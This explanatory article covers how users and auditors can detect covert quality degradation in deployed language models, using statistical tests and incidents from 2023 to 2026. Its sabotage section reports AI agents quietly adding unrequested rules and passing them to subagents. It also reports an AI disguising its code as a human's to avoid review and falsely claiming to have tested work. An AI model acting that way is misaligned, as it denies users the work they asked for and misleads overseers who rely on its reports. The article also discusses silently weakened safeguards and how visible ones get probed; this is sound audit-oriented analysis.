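# How users and auditors can detect covert quality degradation in deployed language models

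## What is covert quality degradation, and why is it hard to see from outside?

Most people who use a large language model don't have a copy of it. They send text to a company's computers through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). The customer sees the model's name, the price and the answer. Only the company knows what it ran to produce that answer, and it can change this at any time, for everyone or for a few customers, without changing the model's name.

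Covert quality degradation is a drop in output quality, deliberate or not, that the provider has not disclosed to the people affected. One possible cause is model substitution, in which a provider answers requests with a different model from the one named and billed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that using a smaller or compressed model can cut the provider's memory and computing costs. They add that a provider may also send overflow requests to another model when the requested one is overloaded.

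How much an outsider can find out depends heavily on who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta with Llama, publish the weights. Many companies can then sell access to the same model, and an auditor with enough hardware can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with theirs. The weights of a closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer and its hosting partners, so an auditor has little to compare the service's answers with except earlier answers from the same service.

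### From prompt to answer

A programmer who keeps calling the same endpoint, meaning one named model offered at one address by one provider, may not keep getting the same version of the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what providers disclose after release, distinguishes an alias, a name whose underlying version can change, from a snapshot, an identifier meant to denote one fixed version. Its clearest example is the alias deepseek-chat, which stayed in service from May 2024 while the Chinese developer DeepSeek took it through ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company moved its alias chat-latest to a newer version in August, October and November 2026. Both companies publish these changes, but the owner of a program that calls the alias gets a different model without doing anything, and the new model may be worse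 at the one task the program performs.

Next, a router decides which machine, and sometimes which model, will handle the request. OpenAI told Plus and Go subscribers that after 160 messages to GPT-5.5 in three hours, their chats would switch to a mini version until the limit reset. Making the same switch without telling users would be model substitution.

The provider then usually puts its own instructions, the system prompt, before the user's text. Outsiders generally cannot read these instructions, and a line or two can affect the quality of responses. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure their effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two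 models whose weights had not changed.

Requests also pass through safety classifiers, which are automated checks that can block or divert them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that on the Claude Fable models, these classifiers run on every request and check files, search results and stored memory as well as the latest message. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger one. If a provider makes a classifier stricter, most users will notice nothing, but a biologist may find the service much less useful.

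Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the provider can set how much. More reasoning generally improves the output but takes longer. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits had made the program look frozen. Three weeks later, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug instead cleared reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

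Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that a model's weights stay fixed for the lifetime of its model ID, but adds that the router, classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally shift behaviour. Outsiders have to take the promise about the weights on trust. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets an external party check whether the model behind an API is the one described in its safety documents. An API response includes a field with the model's name, but the provider fills it in.

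The same weights can run at different numerical precisions. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its calculations. Abraham and Bucknall report that the hosting company Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format and discloses this, while its competitor Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

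The model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The server picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Settings such as temperature, which controls how often the server picks less probable tokens, affect this choice, and a provider can change their defaults too.

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes of this kind into layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights, including quantization. The system layer covers prompts, classifiers, routing, reasoning budgets and tools. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and model swaps in mid-session. A tester who checks only one layer can miss a change in another. Anthropic says the Claude Code problems never affected its API, so a careful test of the API in those weeks would have found nothing wrong, even though the users who complained were right.

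### What counts as covert

A fallback is not covert if the provider announces it, even when the substitute model is weaker. When a Fable classifier diverts a chat to an Opus model, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, API responses name the serving model and mark the point of the handoff. An earlier Fable 5 safeguard lacked any such signal until June 2026, when Anthropic apologised and made it visible (WinBuzzer, 2026).

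A refusal is visible to the user. Anthropic's API, for example, returns it as an ordinary response with the stop reason "refusal" and, usually, the policy area concerned. The user can then object, rephrase or go elsewhere. A user who receives deliberately weak help that looks like an honest attempt doesn't know there is a reason to do any of these.

It is harder to say whether a change of style counts as degradation. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, under the same name, that made its tone "more measured and grounded". Some people will dislike such a change even if the answers are no less correct or useful. But style changes can also affect quality. The 100-word limit in Claude Code, for example, was a rule about length, but it also made coding results worse.

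Covert degradation also differs from what Abraham and Bucknall call a silent update, a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. A silent update can improve the system. Covert degradation can also occur without any update, as when a provider has sold a cheaper substitute under the advertised model's name since the endpoint opened, giving customers less than they were told they would get.

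Whether a loss of quality was intended is a separate question from whether it was disclosed, as the three Claude Code changes show. Anthropic cut the reasoning effort on purpose and explained the cut in a dialog inside the program. Because the change was disclosed, it falls outside the definition, although users still complained that the tool felt less intelligent and most never changed the new default. The reasoning bug was an accident that nobody at the company knew about, but it was still covert because users got worse output without notice. Anthropic introduced the length limit on purpose but did not foresee that it would make the output worse. The company wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models," and all three episodes are consistent with that statement. Outside tests can at best detect a loss of quality, and they provide very little evidence of motive.

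### Why one bad answer proves nothing

Since the server draws tokens at random, the same question can get a good answer once and a poor one five minutes later. Outputs still vary in practice when the temperature is set to zero, even though the server then always takes the most probable token and should in principle give the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces differences between a model's answers to the same prompt to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends on the batch's size, which varies with how busy the server is. Other users' traffic can therefore slightly change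 the calculations behind a user's answer. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, that slight change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

The laboratory sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true. When the laboratory used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all thousand answers were identical. This software is slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

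Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching. They ran each text through a small model twice by itself and once in a batch of 32. The second unbatched run changed none of the 32,640 next-token choices, while batching changed 62 (0.19%), all at points where the two leading candidates were nearly tied. Even at that low rate, differences add up over a long answer. On a set of mathematics problems, before they applied their own training remedy, 53.8% of generated answers differed in at least one token between the unbatched and batched runs.

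OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't let users set the temperature or see log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens), so anyone testing it has to work with randomly sampled text.

### A test the size of a coin toss

Users can test for a decline by asking many questions and calculating how surprising the results would be if nothing had changed. Suppose an endpoint has long solved half of the tasks of a certain kind, and a user who suspects a decline gives it 20 new ones.

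The null hypothesis is that the success rate is still 50%. The user decides in advance to raise the alarm if the endpoint solves five or fewer of the 20 tasks. With a 50% success rate, this would happen about 2.1% of the time, so 2.1% is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the test flags an unchanged endpoint. If the success rate has fallen to 30%, the endpoint will solve five or fewer tasks about 42% of the time. That is the test's power, the probability that it flags an endpoint that has declined this much, so the test would miss this large decline more often than not.

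If the endpoint solves four, the p-value is about 0.6%, which is the probability of a result at least this bad if the null hypothesis is true. This differs from the probability that the endpoint is unchanged, which also depends on how common such declines are. If a thousand users run the same test on a stable endpoint, about 21 will get a false alarm. If only those 21 post their results on a forum, the posts will look like strong evidence of a decline.

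Using more tasks helps, but small losses are still hard to detect. With 100 tasks and an alarm at 41 or fewer successes, the false-alarm rate is about 4%, and the test catches a fall to 30% about 99% of the time. It catches a fall to 45% only about 24% of the time, and the user needs a little over 600 tasks to raise that to 80%. Detection is usually harder in practice because the example treats the old success rate as known, whereas testers usually have to estimate it too, often with the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that two scores from the same questions are not independent, like measurements on the same patients before and after a treatment, and that the calculation has to allow for this.

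### Changed, different, worse

A test can support three separate findings. The first is that the endpoint's output distribution, meaning the probabilities of all the answers it might give, has changed since an earlier date. The second is that this distribution differs from a reference, meaning the trusted outputs or weights the auditor uses for comparison. The third is that the answers are worse by some standard of quality.

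Cai and colleagues state the second kind of question precisely. P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) is the same probability for the endpoint. The honest-provider hypothesis is that the two are equal for every prompt in the range the auditor cares about. An endpoint that answered better than the advertised model would also violate this hypothesis, since it only requires the probabilities to match. Kübler and colleagues instead test whether the share of correct answers has fallen, and a model can pass that test even if many of its individual answers change.

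Kübler and colleagues discuss earlier work in which quantized models lost between 0 and 2% in accuracy while many individual answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They add that such flips often occur even when nobody has altered the model. Still, a loss of under 1% can be real. When they quantized parts of a small Llama model's working memory and attention calculations, accuracy fell by 0.79% across several benchmarks, with a p-value of about 0.00002. No reader would notice a loss of that size in conversation. 8-bit compression also seems to leave no visible mark on the prose. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of four open-weight models from that of their 8-bit copies, and the classifiers' accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing.

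Steady results over time don't show that an endpoint is sound, either. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier. If the bug was there from the start, a comparison with earlier answers would have shown no change until the repair, and then an improvement. Comparison with a reference would have exposed the fault sooner, but only the provider could have supplied one for a closed-weight model. That left users with the third kind of test, which requires image tasks with known answers and some prior idea of how well the model should do on them.

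## Which degradations have come to light, and how good was the users' evidence?

Users have been right about several declines in quality, though they could rarely tell what had caused them. In the two episodes where Anthropic published a full account of its own faults, user complaints prompted the search, and engineers with access to the servers found the causes. People learned of a third degradation by reading a 319-page document in which the company had described it. Outside measurement played a large part in only one of these cases, when a user counted what had changed across thousands of session files.

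### The faults of August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse or erratic answers. Anthropic later traced the reports to three unrelated faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In its worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It disrupted token generation, and some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates engineers' code into chip instructions. The compiler mishandled the step that finds the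 most probable next tokens, so for almost two weeks Haiku 3.5 sometimes picked worse tokens than it would have without the fault.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the running notice on the company's status page, dates the first fault from August 5 to September 4. Anthropic opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks after the fault began. The notice of September 9 listed two bugs. Three days later Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models, and the full postmortem of September 17 described three bugs. Users could not name the causes, which is understandable given that Anthropic took weeks to find them with full access to its servers.

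The reports also contradicted one another. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each fault affected only some platforms and models. Two people could therefore send the same prompt to the same model on the same afternoon and truthfully report opposite experiences. Even in the worst hour, the routing fault affected only 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a report that Claude seemed fine was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Short faults are even harder to establish. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes an earlier one that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, which gave users little time to notice a problem and collect enough answers to prove it.

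Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Users' reports could not confirm or refute this, because a routing bug and a deliberate cut in quality at busy hours can produce the same complaints. The company said that detailed reports from users had helped it isolate the bugs. It promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating reports without compromising users' privacy.

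### Claude Code in spring 2026

The three Claude Code changes produced a similarly confusing mix of complaints because each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. The lower reasoning effort lasted from March 4 to April 7, the bug that discarded old reasoning from March 26 to April 10, and the length limit from April 16 to April 20. Only the length limit reached Opus 4.7. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Staff often used a different build from the public one. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning then hid the reasoning bug from investigators, who needed more than a week to find the cause. Several weeks of testing before the length limit's release had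 also found no loss of quality. The 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of tests afterwards.

Some users also complained that their usage limits were running out too quickly, and Anthropic believes the reasoning bug caused this too. Claude Code saves money by caching text that the servers have already processed. The bug altered the conversation on every turn, so the cached text no longer matched and the servers had to process the conversation again. A report of both forgetfulness and fast-draining limits was therefore a much better clue than a report that Claude had become stupid.

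The most systematic outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (steps in which the model reads a file, edits one or runs a program). She found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it towards changing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. InfoQ (2026) compares the audit with the postmortem and notes that the postmortem does not confirm every claim, but that the symptoms match closely.

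An audit like this is much better evidence than a collection of complaints. The program saves session files whether the work goes well or badly, so a count across all of them isn't biased toward bad days, and other people can repeat it. But the results could have other explanations. The work itself may have changed between the earlier and later sessions, and a change in how the program displays reasoning could distort any measure based on visible reasoning. Editing sooner also isn't worse in itself, since a better model might need to read less. All three of Anthropic's changes could plausibly make Claude think less before acting, so an auditor could tell from the logs that something had happened, but not which change was responsible.

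Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three changes was in force for anyone running an up-to-date copy of the program. If complaints continued at the same rate that week, many of them must have had another cause, perhaps only the reputation Claude Code had acquired by then.

OpenAI made a similar cut in July 2026, when it temporarily reduced the reasoning setting of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Temporary cuts are hard to investigate afterwards because new tests come out normal once the provider restores the setting. Anyone who did not save dated outputs then has to rely on the company's account.

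### How much a wave of complaints proves

Complaints of decline follow many launches, including that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Some probably describe real faults, since providers change the most at launch. But disappointment also has ordinary causes. People first judge a new model by its best published examples, then try it on their own, harder problems. Prompts tuned for the old model may also work less well on the new one, even if the new one is better overall.

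A wave of complaints is stronger evidence of a fault if such waves rarely follow sound releases. Suppose that one release in ten has a real fault, and that complaints follow 90% of the faulty releases. A wave of complaints then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to only about 14% if complaints also follow 60% of sound releases, but to 50% if they follow just 10% of them. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a sudden rise in complaints about a model people have used happily for months deserves more attention than the usual grumbling in launch week. Public trackers that put the same questions to a model every day can help distinguish real faults from false alarms.

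In both of its postmortems, Anthropic also credited users who supplied specific or reproducible examples, and in April it wrote that these users ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems. A reproducible example is useful even when the user is wrong about the cause, because an engineer can run it.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Users had almost nothing to notice in the next case. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model and told the user so. But section 1.5 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, also described measures that would limit the model's effectiveness on requests for help with building frontier language models, without any sign to the user. These requests included work such as building pretraining pipelines (the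 software for the first and largest stage of training), building systems that spread training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes it at length.

Anthropic named several methods, including modifying the prompt before it reached the model. Another was a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that the server adds to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. A third was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights that the server can switch on for selected requests, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In each case the user would get an ordinary-looking answer under the ordinary model name. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the arrangement as a switch to a less capable model.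 The original passage expressly ruled that out, so an auditor who searched for a substituted model would have been looking for the wrong thing.

Anthropic reports in the system card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. The launched version did not increase the model's "apparent distress" compared with the unmodified model, but Anthropic measured this for its research on model welfare, not to assess how easily a user could have recognised a weakened answer.

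Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At that rate, somebody who sampled ordinary requests at random would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including an affected one. But the effect on those organisations might have been large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received deliberately weakened help. AI developers probably send more than average, which would make the share smaller.

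Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed a degradation that users would have struggled to find by testing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers were protesting on social media about the paragraph disclosing it within hours of the release. Their evidence was Anthropic's own description of what it was doing. The word "covert" is an odd fit because the company had published the policy, but most users do not read system cards, and even a user who had read every page would not have known whether a particular answer had been weakened.

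Anthropic gave two reasons in the original passage: recent models can speed up the development of further models, and its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. It argued that enforcing this rule through the safeguards avoids helping the developers most willing to break it. In the revised passage, Anthropic says it worries that other developers might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it remains uncertain how severe this risk is. A spokesperson later cited national security to Quiroz-Gutierrez as a further reason. The United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

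Anthropic's change of course answered only some of its critics' objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to the secrecy, calling it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter, accepts that Anthropic was within its power to use the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, however frustrating users found them, and mainly criticizes the hidden ones. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while denying that help to others, so the frontier would still advance and the company's lead would grow. Making the safeguard visible does not settle whether he is right. That depends partly on whether Anthropic is more careful than the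 developers it would slow down, and partly on how easily they could get similar help elsewhere.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was concerned about the policy's effect on the cause of AI safety, writing that it lent credibility to the argument that laboratories use talk of safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed to research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease, where the question is medical but some of the work is building AI.

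Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed on June 10, the day after the release, to make it visible. In a statement to WIRED, which Willison quotes, the company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and API requests would return a reason for the refusal. On June 11 Anthropic revised the system card and recorded the revision in a changelog at the front, which shows that an earlier version existed but not what it contained.

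### Is there a case for silence?

When Anthropic reversed its original choice, it explained why it had made the safeguard silent. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company pointed out that people can probe a visible safeguard. Somebody who wants help with a forbidden task can reword the request until the warning disappears, learning a little more from each attempt about what the classifier flags. Making a visible safeguard withstand this takes time. A silent one gives an attacker much less feedback, so it can target a narrower set of requests. Anthropic could therefore ship it quickly and wrongly flag very few people.

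This is a reasonable argument, and openness did have a drawback. When the company made the safeguard visible, a spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Some researchers presumably got a refusal or a weaker model when the silent system would have given them a full answer.

Even if it isn't told about the weakening, a well-funded laboratory can run Claude's code, see whether the training goes well, and compare the result with help from another company's model. A student or a small start-up is less able to do this and may conclude that the idea was bad. The weakening could then do the most harm to people Anthropic didn't want to stop, while the intended targets found a way around it.

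Mistakes also do more harm when nobody can see them. A user who is wrongly refused loses a few minutes, while one who receives subtly weakened training code may lose weeks and a good deal of computing time. Hidden mistakes are also harder for the provider to find. Anthropic had relied on user reports to find its faults in 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, and a silent safeguard triggered by mistake removes much of the evidence that would prompt such reports.

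Anthropic's case for hiding its AI development safeguard is harder to accept because the company chose visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attacker might do great damage and has strong reason to probe. If visible safeguards were good enough there, the only apparent reason to use a hidden one for AI development is that it was quicker to build.

A policy of covert degradation also harms users whose answers are not degraded. Once a provider has announced that it will sometimes give worse help on purpose and without notice, every poor answer on a related subject becomes suspect, and the provider has no easy way to show that it didn't degrade that answer.

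### The sabotage claims of November 2026

In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports some of their accusations. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who has worked for Anthropic as a contractor, wrote that Claude models try to undermine AI research at every stage, and that when he confronted Claude, it admitted to a mistake but would not explain it. Jake Kozloski, the founder of the dating start-up Keeper, wrote that Claude had quietly added rules to the company's attraction model that ignored users' stated preferences about skin colour, and had deliberately broken a model for estimating IQ. He published logs from Claude and from the company's Slack.

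Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work or that it weakened answers about AI research while the model was running. He suggested that many of the reports described overcaution. During long tasks, he said, Claude sometimes follows rules of its own making too strictly, and so do models without the new restrictions on AI research. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude als Saboteur?*, adds that Arbus blamed part of the alarm on screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card, which included the passage Anthropic had withdrawn in June.

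Another restriction is current, and Anthropic disclosed it when it released Fable 5.2 and its companion Mythos 5.2. The company said that during training it had limited the models' progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. According to Cornelißen's account of the announcement, both models are about as good as the earlier Opus 5.5 at tasks such as improving language-model architectures and optimising kernels, the small programs that do a chip's heaviest calculations. The company exempted ordinary machine-learning research, interpretability research and programming with agents. It also said that it does not alter the restricted skills while the model is running, although requests on a few topics fall back visibly to Opus 5.

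Under the June policy, Anthropic weakened a model that could do the work, but only for requests that a classifier picked out. With Fable 5.2, everyone gets the same weights with the same announced ceiling, and a buyer can choose another model. Because Anthropic disclosed the limit, it isn't covert degradation, at least where the company has described its reach correctly. The boundary is blurred, as Cornelißen notes, and some users may run into the limit during what they regard as ordinary machine-learning work.

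Outsiders can also test the announcement. If it is accurate, Fable 5.2 should do about as well as Opus 5.5 on kernel optimisation. If Fable 5.2 did much worse, the announced limit would not explain the gap, and the accusation would become more serious.

Some disappointing behaviour may have no hidden cause. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's own system card, that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. An agent that gives up so often could easily look like a saboteur to someone waiting for a result.

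### Logs, comparisons and confessions

Kozloski's logs are the strongest of the November evidence because other people can examine them. According to 凤凰网, they record a long exchange in which Claude appeared to obstruct an engineer who was trying to let users choose matches by race and skin colour. Logs of this kind can establish that the model added a rule, when it did so, and whether it told the engineer, but not why it added the rule. Kozloski thought the model had invented its own moral code and passed it on through its subagents (copies of the model to which it hands parts of a task). Overcaution, which is Arbus's explanation, would produce much the same logs. Whichever explanation is right, the customer got something other than what he had asked for. The case also has little to do with frontier AI research, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic was secretly enforcing its limits on that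 research.

A model may mislead its users without anyone having trained it to, so Arbus could be right that Anthropic did not train Claude for sabotage while some of the complaints about Claude's conduct were also right. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic lists an occasion on which Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

Cornelißen describes a comparison by a developer called Astropulse, who set a model that Claude had overseen for 24,000 training steps beside one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Having a second agent makes this better evidence than an anecdote, but each agent had only one run. Two agents given the same project will make different early choices, and one bad choice can spoil everything that follows. A fair test would start both agents from the same code and data, give them the same computing budget, and be repeated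 several times. Even then, consistently worse results from Claude could reflect a lack of skill. Astropulse also had Gemini audit his other projects, and its report described "active decisions" to slow his tools down. Gemini is a competitor's product and had no access to whatever produced those decisions, so its opinion on motive adds very little.

Several of the accusers relied on what Claude told them when they confronted it. The software developer Drew Breunig objected, in a blog post quoted by 凤凰网, that interrogating a model proves nothing, because after a long and disappointing session it will almost always apologise, even if its choices were correct. A language model writes its reply from the text it is given. When a user asks whether it sabotaged the project, that text contains a failed project and an angry accusation, so an apology is a natural continuation. The model usually has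 no other record of why it made a choice an hour earlier. If it would apologise about as often after honest mistakes as after sabotage, the apology cannot help to tell them apart.

A denial from the model would be no better evidence than a confession. Anthropic's system card also includes a case in which Claude reported that it had tested some work end to end when it had not, so users need to check even its plain statements about what it did. To test how much a confession shows, a user could make the same accusation in sessions where the work went well and count how often Claude confesses.

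A model's account can still be useful when it leads to something a person can inspect. Arbus recommended asking Claude to list the rules it had set itself during a task and deleting the unnecessary ones. The list may be wrong or incomplete, but the user can look for each rule in the code and the session log. A user can verify a claim like "I added a filter in this file" in a minute, but not one like "I did it on purpose".

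According to Cornelißen, nobody had published an independent and reproducible investigation of the claims by November 28. Arbus asked users to send in the IDs of the sessions they were complaining about, which would let Anthropic look for ordinary faults, but nobody outside the company would be able to check the result. The accusers could get better evidence without Anthropic's help by giving Claude the same programming task many times, describing it as AI research in some runs and as something harmless in others, and having the work graded by people who did not know which description was used.

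## How can one show that quality has fallen over time?

The best-known attempt to measure a decline dates from July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when many users were convinced the model had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 questions asking whether a number, such as 17077, is prime. The prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The June version of GPT-4 mostly skipped the reasoning and answered "No", and GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four.

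In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. They then tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime and the June version almost always called them composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. On this reading, GPT-4 had switched from one guess to the other, and neither version could tell primes from composites.

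Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is so expensive that developers do not repeat it for the same model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it strongly affects which capabilities the model displays for a given prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence in the study that it had lost capabilities.

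Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If the scores on primes were the same as before, the March version of GPT-4 must have got about 70% of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that it called almost everything prime, but they used different composites, leaving out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. About 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor, and more than half are even, so the March version could probably recognise the easy ones.

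The balanced test therefore shows a loss. With that prompt, the March version could somewhat distinguish primes from composites, while the June version did about as well as a coin toss. But a different prompt might have brought the step-by-step reasoning back, so the test can't show that the June version had lost the ability. That distinction matters little to a customer whose program uses the old prompt, at least until somebody finds a better prompt. It matters much more to the accusation that OpenAI had swapped in a cheaper model, and the study doesn't support that accusation. Zaharia confirmed that the team was not suggesting intentional degradation.

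The revised paper covers eight tasks, and GPT-4's scores moved in both directions:

| Task | What the score counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (a digit puzzle), step by step | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| 100 sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,506 opinion-poll questions | Any opinion given | 97.6% | 22.1% |
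| 50 easy programming problems | Code accepted as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| 467 visual puzzles | Exact matches | about 25% | 27.4% |

Only some of these are measures of quality. Answering fewer sensitive questions, for example, may be an improvement. The programming result depends on formatting. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put marks around the code that make it display neatly on a web page, and the automatic judge rejected them. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The model was writing better programs but following the instruction less well, and software that ran its output directly would have broken. In the Wikipedia test, formatting instead hurt the March version,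 which sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the surrounding software couldn't read.

OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so Chen and colleagues could test them side by side. Someone who suspects that a single endpoint has changed can't test the old version and has only the answers saved at the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

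The same paper criticizes all the studies it reviews for not stating the resolution of their measurements, roughly the smallest change they could have distinguished from noise. Chen and colleagues came closest by giving each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion poll twice. The March version's answers changed between runs on 2.8% of questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. The two versions' answers differed from each other on 27%, so chance could explain only a small part of that difference.

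### Comparing answers one by one

Suppose an auditor gives an endpoint the same 1,000 questions in May and June, and it gets 700 right in May and 675 in June. If the auditor treats the two scores as independent, the drop of 2.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.1 points. An unchanged endpoint would then show a drop of 2.5 points or more about 11% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that quality fell.

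But the two months' scores aren't independent, because an endpoint tends to get easy questions right both times and very hard ones wrong both times. The auditor can use this by looking at the questions whose result changed. Suppose that of 1,000 questions, the endpoint got 640 right in both months and 265 wrong in both, while 60 went from right to wrong and 35 went from wrong to right. The 95 that changed account for the whole drop, which is (60 − 35)/1,000, or 2.5 percentage points.

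If the endpoint hasn't changed, its May and June answers to a question are two random draws from the same distribution. Right-then-wrong is therefore exactly as likely as wrong-then-right, however hard the question is and however random the sampling. Each of the 95 flips is like the toss of a fair coin. Let *b* be the number that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went the other way. With *n* = *b* + *c* fair tosses, *b* should be about *n*/2, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. The number of standard deviations by which *b* exceeds its expected value is

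z = (b − n/2) / (√n/2) = (b − c) / √(b + c).

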